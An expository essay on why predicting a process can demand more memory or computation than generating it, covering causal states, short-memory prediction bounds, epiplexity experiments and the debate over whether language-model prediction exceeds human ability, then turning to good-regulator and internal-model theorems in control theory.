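The fox can't use the mouse's smaller memory because it can't tell what state the mouse is in. After seeing tails, an onlooker knows only that the machine has a one-in-three chance of writing tails again without a toss.

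Löhr describes a weaker kind of prediction for which the smaller memory is enough. The predictor picks one of the generator's states at random, with probabilities determined by the past, and runs the generator from there to simulate a future. These simulated futures have the same statistics as real ones. But the chosen state doesn't contain the whole forecast. After tails, a predictor that remembered only this state would give the chance of another tails as either 1 or 0.4, when the correct chance is 0.6. Löhr also points out that such a predictor may be unable to update its memory when new observations arrive.

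### When exact prediction needs infinitely many states

The coin's predictor needs only two states, but other simple generators are much harder to predict. One example is a factory machine that depends on one part. A sound part always lasts the day, but it has a 50% chance of cracking by the evening. A cracked part has a 50% chance of failing each day, and when it fails, a mechanic fits a sound one overnight. An observer sees only whether the machine ran or failed. This is a version of the Simple Nonunifilar Source, a standard example that Travers and Crutchfield (2011) analyse in *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines*.

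The observer can't see the part, but can hold a *belief state*, which is a set of probabilities for the hidden states given the observations so far. On the morning after a repair, the part is certainly sound. If the machine runs that day, the chance that the part is cracked by evening is 1/2. Suppose the machine runs the next day too. It was certain to run with a sound part but had only a 1/2 chance of running with a cracked one, so the chance that the part was sound that day rises to 2/3. A sound part has a 1/2 chance of cracking by evening, so the chance that the part is now cracked is 2/3. After n days without a failure, the chance that the part is cracked is n/(n + 1). The chance of a failure the next day is half of that, so it starts at 0 and rises through 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and 2/5 towards 1/2.

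Every extra day without a failure changes the forecast, so each number of failure-free days is a separate causal state, and there are infinitely many. The process has only two hidden states and needs 1 bit of memory, but the exact predictor needs about 2.71 bits on average (*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, 2014). The average is finite because long runs without a failure are rare.

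In another of Löhr's examples, an exact predictor would need infinitely many bits as well. A machine is in one of two hidden conditions, 0 or 1. With probability 0.8, say, it prints the label of its condition and stays in it. Otherwise it prints the other label and tosses a fair coin to choose its next condition. After it prints a 1, an observer's probability that it is in condition 1 is between one half and one. After a 0, that probability is between zero and one half. Each earlier label narrows the range further, as each digit of a decimal narrows down a number. The probability therefore preserves nearly the whole past, and an exact predictor can't discard any of it. Yet the past and future share at most 1 bit, because they are connected only through the machine's current condition, which is one of two.

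Both examples are *hidden Markov models*, machines in which the next hidden state and the output depend only on the present hidden state and chance. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) argue in *Divergent Predictive States* that, for most finite machines of this kind, an optimal predictor must track uncountably many states.

Grassberger (2024), in *On three papers by Jurgens & Crutchfield*, disputes the word "uncountable" because any real observer has seen only a finite number of outputs, and there are only countably many finite records. Grassberger adds that Jurgens and Crutchfield's method of updating beliefs is the standard forward algorithm for hidden Markov models, and that merging beliefs that lead to the same forecasts gives the causal states. But Grassberger agrees that the memory needed can be infinite, so the disagreement doesn't change the comparison between predicting and generating.

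A predictor that starts from a finite record can need more memory than one with an infinite past. Suppose someone picks one of two differently weighted coins and tosses it forever. An observer with an infinite past knows which coin it is and needs only 1 bit to remember it. An observer who has seen only n tosses has to keep a count of the heads, because each count implies a different forecast. Löhr shows that the memory required grows roughly as the logarithm of n.

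In other processes, certain outputs can let a predictor discard everything it saw before. A failure at the factory makes all earlier days irrelevant because the failed part is replaced with a sound one. Grassberger searched 256 simple models and found that 108 of them have a string of outputs that returns an observer to what they knew before their first observation, whatever came before it.

### What the predictor's states correspond to

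An exact predictor for the factory could store the probability that the part is cracked or just count the days since the last failure. Each count corresponds to one probability, so the two memories are equivalent. With enough old logbooks, a clerk who had never heard of cracks could work out the failure rate for each count and predict as well as an engineer who had studied the part.

The name "causal states" can therefore mislead. Shalizi and Crutchfield deliberately use "causal" in David Hume's weak sense, that one kind of event regularly follows another, and add only that the regularity may be probabilistic. *Reductions of Hidden Information Sources* (Ay and Crutchfield, 2004) makes the stronger claim that the causal states and the transitions between them capture all of a source's internal structure. This can't be right if internal structure means the mechanism. As Travers and Crutchfield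 note, if any hidden Markov model generates a process, infinitely many do. These models all have the same causal states, which can't be a copy of every one of their mechanisms. Ay and Crutchfield acknowledge that many models usually fit the same observations, and recommend using the states that are effective for prediction.

Sometimes, though, an exact predictor's states do match the hidden ones. Travers and Crutchfield prove that the causal states correspond one for one to the hidden states in any finite hidden Markov model that meets three conditions: the model can get from each state to every other, the present state and the output together determine the next state, and no two states imply the same future. Suppose someone tosses two differently weighted coins in turn. No single toss shows which coin comes next, but the observer's uncertainty about this almost certainly shrinks exponentially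 as the tosses accumulate, and in the end the predictor has one state for each coin. The factory part fails the second condition because a sound part that has lasted the day may or may not have cracked by evening.

The croupier with two weighted coins meets both conditions, so the predictor's two states match the two coins. If the machine with secret decisions replaced the croupier, the same predictor would work just as well, but its states would no longer match the machine's hidden states. Whether a predictor's states copy the hidden ones therefore depends on the process it predicts.

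A predictor can still store its forecasts as beliefs about hidden states, as researchers have found in transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. But accuracy alone doesn't require this format, since any memory that distinguishes the causal states would be enough.

### Predicting well from recent observations

Exact prediction takes more memory partly because it requires distinctions that hardly affect the forecast. The chance of a failure at the factory is 5/12 after five days without one, and it never rises above 1/2. A predictor that treats all runs of five or more days without a failure alike has six states instead of infinitely many, and its average error is only about 0.00005 bits a day. Grassberger suggests measuring complexity by how fast the memory must grow as the error shrinks towards zero.

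Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved a general result about predictors that use only recent observations. Imagine a table with a row for every possible sequence of the last L observations, and in each row the true probabilities of what comes next after that sequence. If I is the mutual information between the past and the future, then

average error ≤ I/L.

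The error here is measured against a predictor that knows the whole past and all the probabilities.

To see why, take any block of L observations, x₁ to x_L. The information that everything before the block gives about the block cannot exceed I, and it can be added up one observation at a time:

I(past; x₁) + I(past; x₂|x₁) + … + I(past; x_L|x₁, …, x_{L−1}) ≤ I.

Each term is the average error at that step of a forecaster who has seen only the observations since the block began. The table uses the last L observations, which go back at least that far, so its average error at each step is no larger. Its errors over the L steps therefore add up to at most I and average at most I/L.

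Sharan and colleagues also explain the result in terms of surprise. If the table predicts badly because it lacks some fact about the distant past, the next observation tends to reveal something about that fact. The table can then use that observation for the next L steps, which improves its forecasts. Since the past contains only I bits about the future, the table can fail this way only a limited amount of the time.

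The result is surprising because I doesn't limit the memory needed for exact prediction. Sharan and colleagues point to cases where this memory is exponential in I, and exactly predicting Löhr's machine with two conditions takes infinite memory. Yet that machine's past and future share at most 1 bit of information, so predicting from a table of its last 100 outputs gives an average error of at most 0.01 bits.

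For a hidden Markov model with n hidden states, I is at most log₂ n, because the present hidden state is the only link between the past and the future. A source with 1,024 hidden states therefore has an I of at most 10 bits. With L = 100, the average error is at most 10/100, or 0.1 bits. An error of 0.1 bits is large enough to matter. A forecaster who always gives an event a probability of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.68 has about the same error. To guarantee an average error of at most 0.01 bits, the table would have to cover the last 1,000 observations.

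The limit holds however long the source takes to forget its starting point, even if it never does. For example, a source might repeat a fixed string of 1,024 binary digits forever. Its present position depends on where it was a million digits ago, but a predictor doesn't need to look that far back. If the string was chosen at random, any 30 consecutive digits will almost certainly identify the position, and the table will then predict every later digit correctly.

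The error can be far below the limit. The six-state predictor at the factory is equivalent to a table of the last five days. Since I is at most 1 bit there, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 0.2 bits, a limit nearly 4,000 times the actual error.

### What a short memory costs

A table with a row for each sequence of the last 100 binary outputs could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 10³⁰, which is far too many to store. A simple source may produce only a few of these sequences, as the repeating string does, but a complicated one may produce very many.

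The predictor also has to learn the table's rows from data. Sharan and colleagues show that, for a hidden Markov model, the frequencies in a single long record are good enough, but the required length of the record grows exponentially with L. According to *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024), even when observations are independent of one another, the best achievable error is proportional to k/n, where k is the number of possible symbols and n is the number of observations. Each row of the table poses a similar problem, and has to be learned from the occasions when its own sequence came up.

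By comparison, about a million numbers are enough to specify the source with 1,024 hidden states, roughly one transition probability for each pair of states. So the table can be vastly larger than a description of the process it predicts, even though it contains no hidden states. It stores a separate prediction for every recent past instead of modelling the source.

Sharan and colleagues also prove that a much shorter window isn't enough for some sources. For certain hidden Markov models with n states, no predictor can keep its average error below ε if it sees only the last c(log n)/ε observations, where c is a fixed constant. This is true however much computing power the predictor has, so no method can improve on the I/L limit in general by more than a constant factor.

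With unlimited computing power, a learner could find a good model of the source from roughly as many observations as there are numbers describing it, about a million. But Sharan and colleagues show that for some sources with many possible symbols, any computationally efficient method needs about as much data as the table does. Their proof assumes that certain puzzles with many interlocking constraints are hard to solve, which researchers believe but have not proved.

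A slightly weaker result for sources with few symbols is based on a problem called parity with noise. In this problem, an output depends on whether an unknown selection of earlier outputs contains an odd or even number of ones, with occasional errors. Someone who knows the whole selection can predict the output easily. Someone who knows all but one of its members can only guess, because the missing one could make the total either odd or even. Nearly correct selections therefore give a learner little to guide the search. The data contain enough information to identify the hidden rule, so the obstacle is the computation needed to find it.

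### What average error hides

Sharan and colleagues read their theorem partly as a warning that a low average error is poor evidence that a system has captured long-range structure. A table of recent observations may have a small average error even though it can't track a plot or retain a promise made a hundred pages earlier.

Suppose a document of a million binary digits begins with a random 20-digit reference number and ends by repeating it, and all the other digits are random too. A predictor with a perfect memory would get the last 20 digits right. A second predictor, which uses only the previous 100 digits, would have to guess them, with a loss of 1 bit each. Averaged over the document, this adds only 0.00002 bits per digit. If the second predictor's job were to give the reference number at the end, however, it would be right about once in a million attempts.

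Sharan and colleagues cite *Sunspring*, a short science-fiction film scripted by an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. Each sentence of the dialogue mostly made sense, but the film had no overall plot. For other uses, they think average prediction error is the right measure. Someone who trades in a market every day mainly cares about the total result, and a program that recognises printed characters can gain a lot from knowing which letters usually follow one another.

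Where long-range structure matters, they suggest testing a predictor only at selected moments, as a comprehension question tests a reader after a story. Another option is to give more credit for correctly predicting uncommon words, since the usual average gives too much for guessing words like "a" and "the". But they suspect that a version of their theorem would apply to some of these weighted scores, in which case a predictor with a short memory could also do well on them.

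## Why predicting an output can be harder than producing it

In the parity puzzle, the data are enough to identify the rule, but finding it takes too much computation. Too much computation can also make an output harder to predict than to produce. Multiplying 89 by 97 takes a minute with a pencil and gives 8,633. Someone who sees only 8,633 can find its two prime factors by trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, but 89 is the 24th prime they will try. If the primes have a thousand digits each, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but no published method could recover them from the product in a practical time on existing computers.

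Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, disputed the common argument that GPTs, the language models behind ChatGPT, can't become more capable than the people whose writing they learn to predict. He noted that the internet probably contains lists that give the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever made such a list could choose the primes first and multiply them, but a program that predicts the list from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it. Lists of hashes followed by the original texts pose the same problem, because a hash function turns a text into a short scrambled code that is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

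Yudkowsky also gives less mathematical examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, so predicting the section means predicting how the experiment turned out. A lyricist can spend an hour on a verse that the program has to predict word by word, with only a little computation for each word. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistakes they will make requires knowing them well. An actress who could do that would play them with all their errors without being equally error-prone herself.

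### The culprit and the clues

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar example in a 2019 talk quoted in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Near the end of a murder mystery, the text reveals the criminal's name. Sutskever argued that if a model can predict the name, it must have worked out from the evidence who did it.

The writer may never have worked this out, because a writer can choose the culprit first and then invent clues to fit. A reader has to go the other way, from the clues to the culprit. Bayes' rule shows what this involves:

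P(culprit | clues) = P(culprit) × P(clues | culprit) / P(clues).

A mystery writer needs clues that fit one culprit. The reader also needs the overall probability of the clues, P(clues), and has to consider how well they fit every suspect, because P(clues) is a sum over all of them. That is manageable with eight suspects. But if the hidden facts are n independent yes-or-no choices, the sum has 2ⁿ terms, and a predictor needs either a shortcut or a lot of time.

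Sutskever's "must" is too strong, though. A predictor might guess the murderer's name because its training data included a review, or because this author's murderers are usually doctors. Solving the case also earns little reward, since a single name hardly affects the average score.

### Hard tasks and limited predictors

Yudkowsky concluded that predicting internet text is "harder than being an actual human". In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit agreed that predicting text doesn't limit a program to human ability, but thought the comparison ill-formed because being a human isn't a task with a fixed difficulty. Brains also predict what their senses will detect, and doing this perfectly would be as open-ended as predicting all text perfectly. (Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes predictive coding, a neuroscience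 theory that the brain organises itself by making such predictions.) Which task is harder depends on how well each must be done. GPT-4 predicted text better than people can, but it couldn't have predicted what a person sees well enough to get through a day.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that human ability isn't enough to solve the prediction task. One later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accused him of making a bold claim and then defending a modest one. Another thought the post had made only the modest claim, that training continues to reward improvement beyond the human level. The modest claim is true and is enough to refute the argument Yudkowsky was answering.

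Kulveit also objected that we can't infer much about what a system will learn just by knowing what its loss function rewards. People would profit from predicting lottery numbers, but they can't, and we can infer almost nothing about their abilities from the prize. A system with limited resources uses them where they reduce error most. It might predict a person's systematic errors by imitating the process that causes them, such as a habit of forgetting to carry the one. But trying to predict random slips would usually waste those resources.

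Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a related point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players see their opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Yet a program that wins a third of its games may be choosing at random. Similarly, the difficulty of perfect prediction is poor evidence of how capable a far-from-perfect predictor is.

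### Predicting people's reasoning

Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful reasoning *in order to* predict what people will write or *by* predicting it. The loss function doesn't settle this. One could ask a model directly for the outcome of a news story, then ask it to predict what a person would write while thinking the story through step by step. If the step-by-step answer is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying the steps people use. Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways, because a model also picks up facts about news stories that people never put into words.

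In the detective story example, a program that infers the culprit as it reads has worked back from the clues itself. A program that identifies the culprit only by writing out a detective's deductions has learned how people reason about clues, which is a different part of the process that produces such texts.

In the comments on the same post, titotal thought that a model trained only on human chess games would mostly learn to predict how players like Magnus Carlsen think, and would lose badly to a chess engine. Tom Shlomi answered that texts often give outcomes before the events that led to them. If game records list the winner before the moves, asking a good enough predictor for a game that White wins should produce superhuman play.

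This is less certain than Shlomi suggests. Suppose White chooses equally often between two moves, and wins 60% of the time after one and 40% after the other. The better move then appears in 60% of the games White won. Naming the winner therefore makes an ideal predictor assign higher probabilities to better moves, and over a whole game this might remove many blunders. But an excellent move that people almost never play would still be improbable.

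### A theorem about one-way functions

A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to invert with feasible computing power. Finzi and colleagues used such functions to prove that the order of the data can affect how well a limited predictor does. Let X be a random string of n bits and let Y = f(X), where f is a one-way function that gives every n-bit string a different n-bit output. For a predictor with unlimited computing power, the order makes no difference:

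H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y) = n.

Whichever string comes first costs n bits, because it looks completely random, and the other costs nothing because it follows from the first.

Now suppose the predictor must be efficient, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If X comes first, the total is still about n bits, since computing Y from X is easy. If Y comes first, the predictor has to assign a probability to the correct X. Drawing a guess from its probabilities is a way to try to invert f, and the guess is right as often as the average probability the predictor gives to the correct X. But f is one-way, so for every fixed power c, that average eventually falls below 1/nᶜ as n grows. The expected loss is then at least c log₂ n bits. Since this holds for every c, the extra loss grows faster than any fixed multiple of log₂ n.

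The proven gap is much smaller than the n bits a predictor would lose if it could only guess, and the theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which is a conjecture. The theorem also implies that an efficient predictor that does well when X comes first must violate Bayes' theorem, because the probability it gives to some pairs of strings depends on which string comes first.

Finzi and colleagues also tested the effect of order on transformers using Rule 30, an *elementary cellular automaton*. This is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once based on their own values and those of their two neighbours. Under Rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both 0, and otherwise takes the opposite value. They joined the ends of the row and ran the rule for eight steps. Networks that saw the starting row first reached the lowest possible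 loss on the final row, but networks that saw the final row first did not reach the lowest possible loss on the starting row.

Rule 30 can be inverted quickly when the whole row is visible, although Finzi and colleagues describe it as believed to be one-way. A cell's new value, together with the old values of that cell and its right neighbour, determines the old value of its left neighbour. A program can try all four combinations of old values for two adjacent cells, work leftwards around the ring to fill in the others, and check whether each result fits. Each row therefore has at most four possible predecessors, so eight steps back give at most 65,536 possible starting rows, however many cells there are. The gap therefore shows only that these networks didn't learn an efficient inverse.

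### Structure and randomness for a limited observer

The theorem concerns how unpredictable the data remain. Finzi and colleagues also wanted to measure how much a limited predictor has to learn. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is its expected log loss. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, and its expected loss is the data's *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this much time can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

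A page of zeros has low entropy and low epiplexity. A page of random digits has high entropy but low epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every digit the same probability. The output of a good pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string, also looks almost random to an efficient observer and has almost no epiplexity. To an observer with unlimited computing power, it contains no more randomness than the seed. The data-processing inequality still holds, because it concerns the information available to that unlimited observer.

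Epiplexity also depends on what the observer has already seen. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the epiplexity of simulated price paths can collapse once the observer has the simulator's code.

Nobody can search all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks. Their simpler method plots a network's loss during training and measures the area between the curve and its final level. A large area means the network kept learning structure for a long time. A more rigorous method counts the bits needed to train one network on another's outputs. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times larger, but the two tend to rank similar datasets in the same order.

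They applied the more rigorous method to chess games from the website Lichess, written either with the moves before the final board or with the board before the moves. Working out the board from the moves only requires applying each move in turn, but recovering the moves from the board is much harder. With enough computing power, networks trained with the board first ended with a higher loss but also a higher estimated epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, they matched the other networks on chess puzzles and were better at judging which side was ahead. The networks seem to have learned more about positions when the outcome came first, which gives some support to Shlomi's point about order.

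### Inferring what the generator leaves out

Two experiments by Finzi and colleagues come closer to the detective story, because the generator uses information that the predictor isn't given. In one, a program runs Rule 30 for four steps on 32 random cells, then deletes h bits from its record of the starting row. The network receives the remaining bits and has to predict the final row one cell at a time. It can't determine the deleted bits at first, but each cell of the final row may rule out some of their possible values.

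The program doesn't have to infer the deleted bits, because it runs the rule before deleting them. The best predictor has a total loss of h bits, since there are 2ʰ equally likely ways to fill the gap. The networks reached this minimum, but the computation they needed in training grew exponentially with h. Finzi and colleagues think this fits a strategy of running the rule on every candidate for the missing bits and rejecting those that disagree with the cells seen so far. They tested only up to h = 5, which gives 32 candidates, and inferred the strategy from the loss instead of finding it inside the network. The estimated epiplexity also rose when the network had to infer missing bits.

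The other experiment allows a kind of inference that takes less computation. For each example, a program draws a random table that gives, for each of eight symbols, the probability that each of the eight comes next. It uses the table to generate a sequence of 512 symbols, then hides these probabilities for h of the eight symbols. The network can look up the current symbol's probabilities if they are visible, but otherwise it has to estimate them from what followed that symbol earlier in the sequence.

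The generator has the whole table, so it never does this counting. But the networks' final loss matched the lowest possible loss for a predictor that uses both lookup and counting, and the loss curves suggest that they learned lookup first. Estimated epiplexity was higher when the network needed both strategies than when the table was fully visible or fully hidden.

To predict the sequence well, a predictor therefore has to estimate the hidden probabilities used to generate it. Training a network to match the data can thus teach it a method of estimation, which the generator doesn't contain. Finzi and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that there is no fixed limit to how much longer the best predictor's program can be than the generator's, even if the predictor has more time to run.

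### How limited computing power can require more concepts

A predictor can also need more computation than the generator when nothing is hidden. In another experiment, networks saw the full starting row of a 64-cell cellular automaton and had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under Rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the row has moved 48 places to the right. The networks learned this quickly. Under Rule 30, they made no progress. The starting row determines the answer, and a short program can compute it, but the networks couldn't do so with the computation they had.

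Rule 54 was between these extremes. Under this rule, a cell changes if either neighbour is 1 and otherwise stays the same. The rule produces *gliders*, small patterns that travel along the row and interact when they collide. A predictor that can't run every step can still make useful forecasts if it can identify the gliders and predict the results of their collisions. This takes a longer program than the rule itself, but less computation than running every step. The networks' loss fell slowly during training, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

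Finzi and colleagues then compared two ways of predicting Rule 54 after 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others first predicted every fourth row. With limited computing power, the direct method was better, and its epiplexity rose at first as the researchers allowed more computation. Beyond a certain amount, the step-by-step method suddenly became better, and the epiplexity of the best predictor dropped sharply. The step-by-step networks probably had enough computation to learn the simple rule and apply it repeatedly, so they no longer needed a collection of facts about gliders. The researchers inferred this from the learning curves and didn't identify gliders inside the networks.

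On this account, *emergence*, the appearance of patterns that are not obvious from the rules, depends partly on the observer. An observer with enough computation can use the simple rule, while one with less may need concepts for the patterns the rule produces. In chess, for example, a short program with enough computation could play perfectly by searching every line of play, without any ideas about openings or the value of a bishop. AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself, couldn't search every line, so it used a network with tens of millions of adjustable numbers. Finzi and colleagues think Rule 54 is unusual because an observer can feasibly use the simple rule, and that for most natural data, more computation will reveal more structure, not less.

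Sometimes the only useful pattern a predictor can learn is how often each outcome occurs. The Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic system, move a point along a butterfly-shaped path. Finzi and colleagues trained a network to predict the point's position after small errors would have grown by a factor of about 10 trillion. Giving the network a rounded starting position barely improved its forecasts, but it did learn roughly how often the point visits each part of the path.

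### Where the asymmetry breaks down

Whether prediction is harder than production depends on the methods available. A faster way to factor numbers would make Yudkowsky's list easier to predict, even though the list itself would stay the same. Similarly, someone with the private key can read an encrypted message at once. Prediction can also be easier than production, since a parliament may debate for weeks before a vote whose result was never in doubt. Yudkowsky's claim that predicting something "in general" takes more intelligence than generating a realistic example is therefore too broad.

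Text also leaves out many of the circumstances that produced it. If a novelist changed the culprit after a quarrel with an editor, and the quarrel left no mark on the book, modeling the quarrel does not help predict the text. In NVIDIA's *AI Opener*, Sutskever says that a network trained to predict text learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". The blog New Savanna objects that such a network can at best approximate the mental models that people express in writing, because it has no access to the world itself. A text may indeed reveal much more about its writer's ideas than about the events it describes. But the objection goes too far, since a table of measured tide heights carries information about the sea that people could record without understanding it.

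*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of a book about the dangers of AI, argues that a model able to predict a physicist's new answer to a question must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the physicist. Current language models aren't a clean test of this argument. The page notes that only early models, such as GPT-2 and the first GPT-3, were trained purely on prediction. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its outputs succeed at a task. A model trained not to swear may give a joke another ending even if it can predict that the joke probably ends in a swear word. If such a model solves a new physics problem, the ability may have come from predicting text, from practice at solving problems, or from both. A cleaner test would take a model trained only on prediction and ask it about results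 that were unpublished when its training ended.

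## When controlling an environment requires a model of it

Unlike a predictor, which only has to get its forecasts right, a controller has to act, and its actions change what happens next. Whether it needs a model of its environment depends on what it has to achieve, what it can sense while acting, and how many goals it may have to pursue.

### How many responses a controller needs

Suppose a river has eight possible currents, which carry a ferry between zero and seven jetties downstream. The helmsman has only two headings: straight across, and one that brings the ferry ashore one jetty further upstream. If he knows the current, he can group the eight currents into four neighbouring pairs and land at one jetty for each pair, but the ferry will still land at four different jetties over time. To land at the same jetty every day, he needs eight headings.

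Ashby called this the *law of requisite variety*. A regulator that responds in the same way to two different disturbances will get two different outcomes, as *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains, so

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, which can be measured in bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. K is the variety that passive buffering removes. The ferry has 3 bits of disturbance and 1 bit of response, which leaves 2 bits of outcome, or four jetties. A deeper keel might remove another bit by making neighbouring currents push the ferry equally far.

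A controller needs to respond only to disturbances that affect the outcome, so it can be far simpler than its surroundings. The river may contain millions of eddies, but the helmsman can ignore those that don't move the ferry. The law sets a minimum number of responses but doesn't specify how the helmsman chooses among them.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970) went further in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. In their setup, the system's state S (the current) and the regulator's action R (the heading) together determine an outcome Z (the jetty). Each state has a fixed probability. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z. Entropy measures only how consistent the outcome is, so a regulator that always lands the ferry at the same wrong jetty is optimal.

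In any given current, all the headings an optimal helmsman uses must lead to the same jetty. If some led to jetty 3 and others to jetty 5, he could lower the entropy of the outcome by always choosing whichever of the two the ferry reaches more often overall, so he would not have been optimal. If several headings lead to the same jetty, he can drop all but one without changing the result. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has exactly one action for each state, which makes its action a function of the state, R = h(S).

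Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system, and concluded that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment. They acknowledged that other regulators may be just as successful, but considered them unnecessarily complex. They also admitted that "model" can be defined in so many ways that one could seem to prove almost anything by adjusting the definition.

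John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the theorem's proof lets the regulator see the state directly, so a regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that h, the mapping from states to the regulator's actions, can be constant. If one heading were best in every current, a ferry with its rudder tied in place would count as a model of the river. The theorem also doesn't involve change over time, so nothing in the regulator has to correspond to how the river behaves from hour to hour.

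### When memory has to hold an estimate of the state

Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, repaired the theorem in two steps. He first gave the regulator imperfect evidence instead of the state, and had it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The action of the simplest optimal regulator then depends only on the probabilities that the evidence implies for the state, but the regulator needn't calculate them. A ferry master could follow a rule such as "stay in port if the gauge is above the red line" without estimating the chance of a flood.

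The second step adds a delay. The regulator receives evidence, stores what it needs, and only later learns which decision it faces. Suppose the ferry master reads the gauge in the morning and learns in the afternoon what the day's cargo pays. A flood would cost him £1,000. If every cargo pays the same, his morning note can just be "sail" or "stay". If the fee varies, he needs to record more. A cargo that pays £350 is worth taking when the chance of a flood is 0.3 but not when it is 0.4, so he needs different notes for those two mornings. If any fee is possible, he needs a different note for each chance of a flood, but mornings with the same chance can share a note even if the gauge readings differed.

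Wentworth proved that a regulator's memory must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities for the system's state if four conditions hold. The regulator must make optimal decisions, keep early evidence until it learns its task, store as little information as possible, and face tasks varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities call for different actions in at least one of them. The memory can store the probabilities in any format, so the ferry master could record the chance of a flood as a colour. This is a much better argument for an internal estimate than the original theorem, but the estimate is of the river's state and need not include how the river would respond to each of the ferry master's actions.

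### Copying the pattern of a disturbance

Conant and Ashby considered it primitive to control something by reacting to errors. A cow reacts to an error when it generates heat after its blood temperature falls. It can also react to the cause: when its skin senses a cold wind, its body starts to warm up before its blood cools. But control engineers have found that reacting to errors can eventually remove them completely if the disturbance follows a pattern that the controller can reproduce.

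Suppose a ferry's autopilot turns the rudder by 2 degrees for every metre the ferry has drifted off its line, and the rudder must be at 10 degrees to counter a steady current. The ferry settles 5 metres off the line, because on the line the rudder would return to zero. Engineers can fix this by adding an *integrator*, a component that keeps a running total of past drift and turns the rudder in proportion to it. The total changes until the drift is zero, then stays constant and holds the rudder at 10 degrees. If the current strengthens, the total adjusts again.

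The integrator works because, like the current, it stays constant when nothing disturbs it. To counter a tidal current that rises and falls, the autopilot would need a component that oscillates at the same frequency. Francis and Wonham (1975) proved in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* that a linear system needs both feedback and a model of the dynamics of the outside signals to keep this kind of control despite small changes in its parameters.

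Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a more general version that uses only sets and functions. While tracking is perfect, there is no error to drive the controller, so it runs by itself. To go on countering a changing disturbance, it has to change in step with it. If γ(x) is the controller's state when the outside world is in state x, and α_E and α_C move the world and the controller forward by one step, then

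α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α_E(x)).

Moving the world forward and then looking up the matching controller state gives the same result as looking up the matching state first and then moving the controller forward. The controller's states and changes therefore correspond to the world's, which meets the definition of a model used here. But the autopilot's model covers only the pattern of the river's current, which in the simplest case is constant.

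The theorem also depends on strong assumptions, including that different states of the outside world leave different traces in the controller. A reader of *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation posted on LessWrong, complained that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The person who replied largely agreed, but said Wonham and his colleagues claim that real controllers meet these assumptions when they are working properly. Many real controllers probably don't meet them. *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* points out that some systems keep updating their internal state from observations, so they never run without outside input, and that treating small errors as zero may not work in chaotic systems.

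Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that neither theorem is evidence that agents need internal models, because the theorems' definitions of a model also cover systems that don't use one. Thobani says a model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, in a form the agent can use to guide its behaviour. The autopilot's running total tracks the strength of the current and steers the rudder, but at most it predicts that the current will continue.

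### The world as its own best model

A ferryman who can always see the jetty may not even need a running total. If he keeps pointing the bow at the jetty, a current weaker than the ferry's own speed will bend his path but won't stop him from arriving. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar, more general argument in his 1991 essay "Intelligence without Representation". He wrote that the world is its own best model, because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot can sense the world again whenever it needs to, instead of maintaining a description that may be wrong.

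Brooks built robots from layers that each connected sensing directly to action. One robot, Genghis, could walk without a central controller. He argued that any central representation in such a machine exists only in an observer's mind. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later complaint that critics often took him to reject every kind of representation. He mainly objected to the idea that a robot needs an objective inventory of the world, with an entry for each object it identifies and tracks over time.

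His argument works best when an agent can sense what matters in time to act on it. The ferry master can't do this, because he has left the gauge by the time he hears about the cargo. Someone who has to choose between two routes and can't turn back has the same problem. But for many tasks, constant sensing can replace a model, and some of the simplest examples come from animals and bacteria.

### Beliefs that an observer can ascribe

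In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) accept that many successful machines have no obvious model, but prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. They assume that time passes in steps and that nothing happens by chance. An observer chooses a "good set", the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

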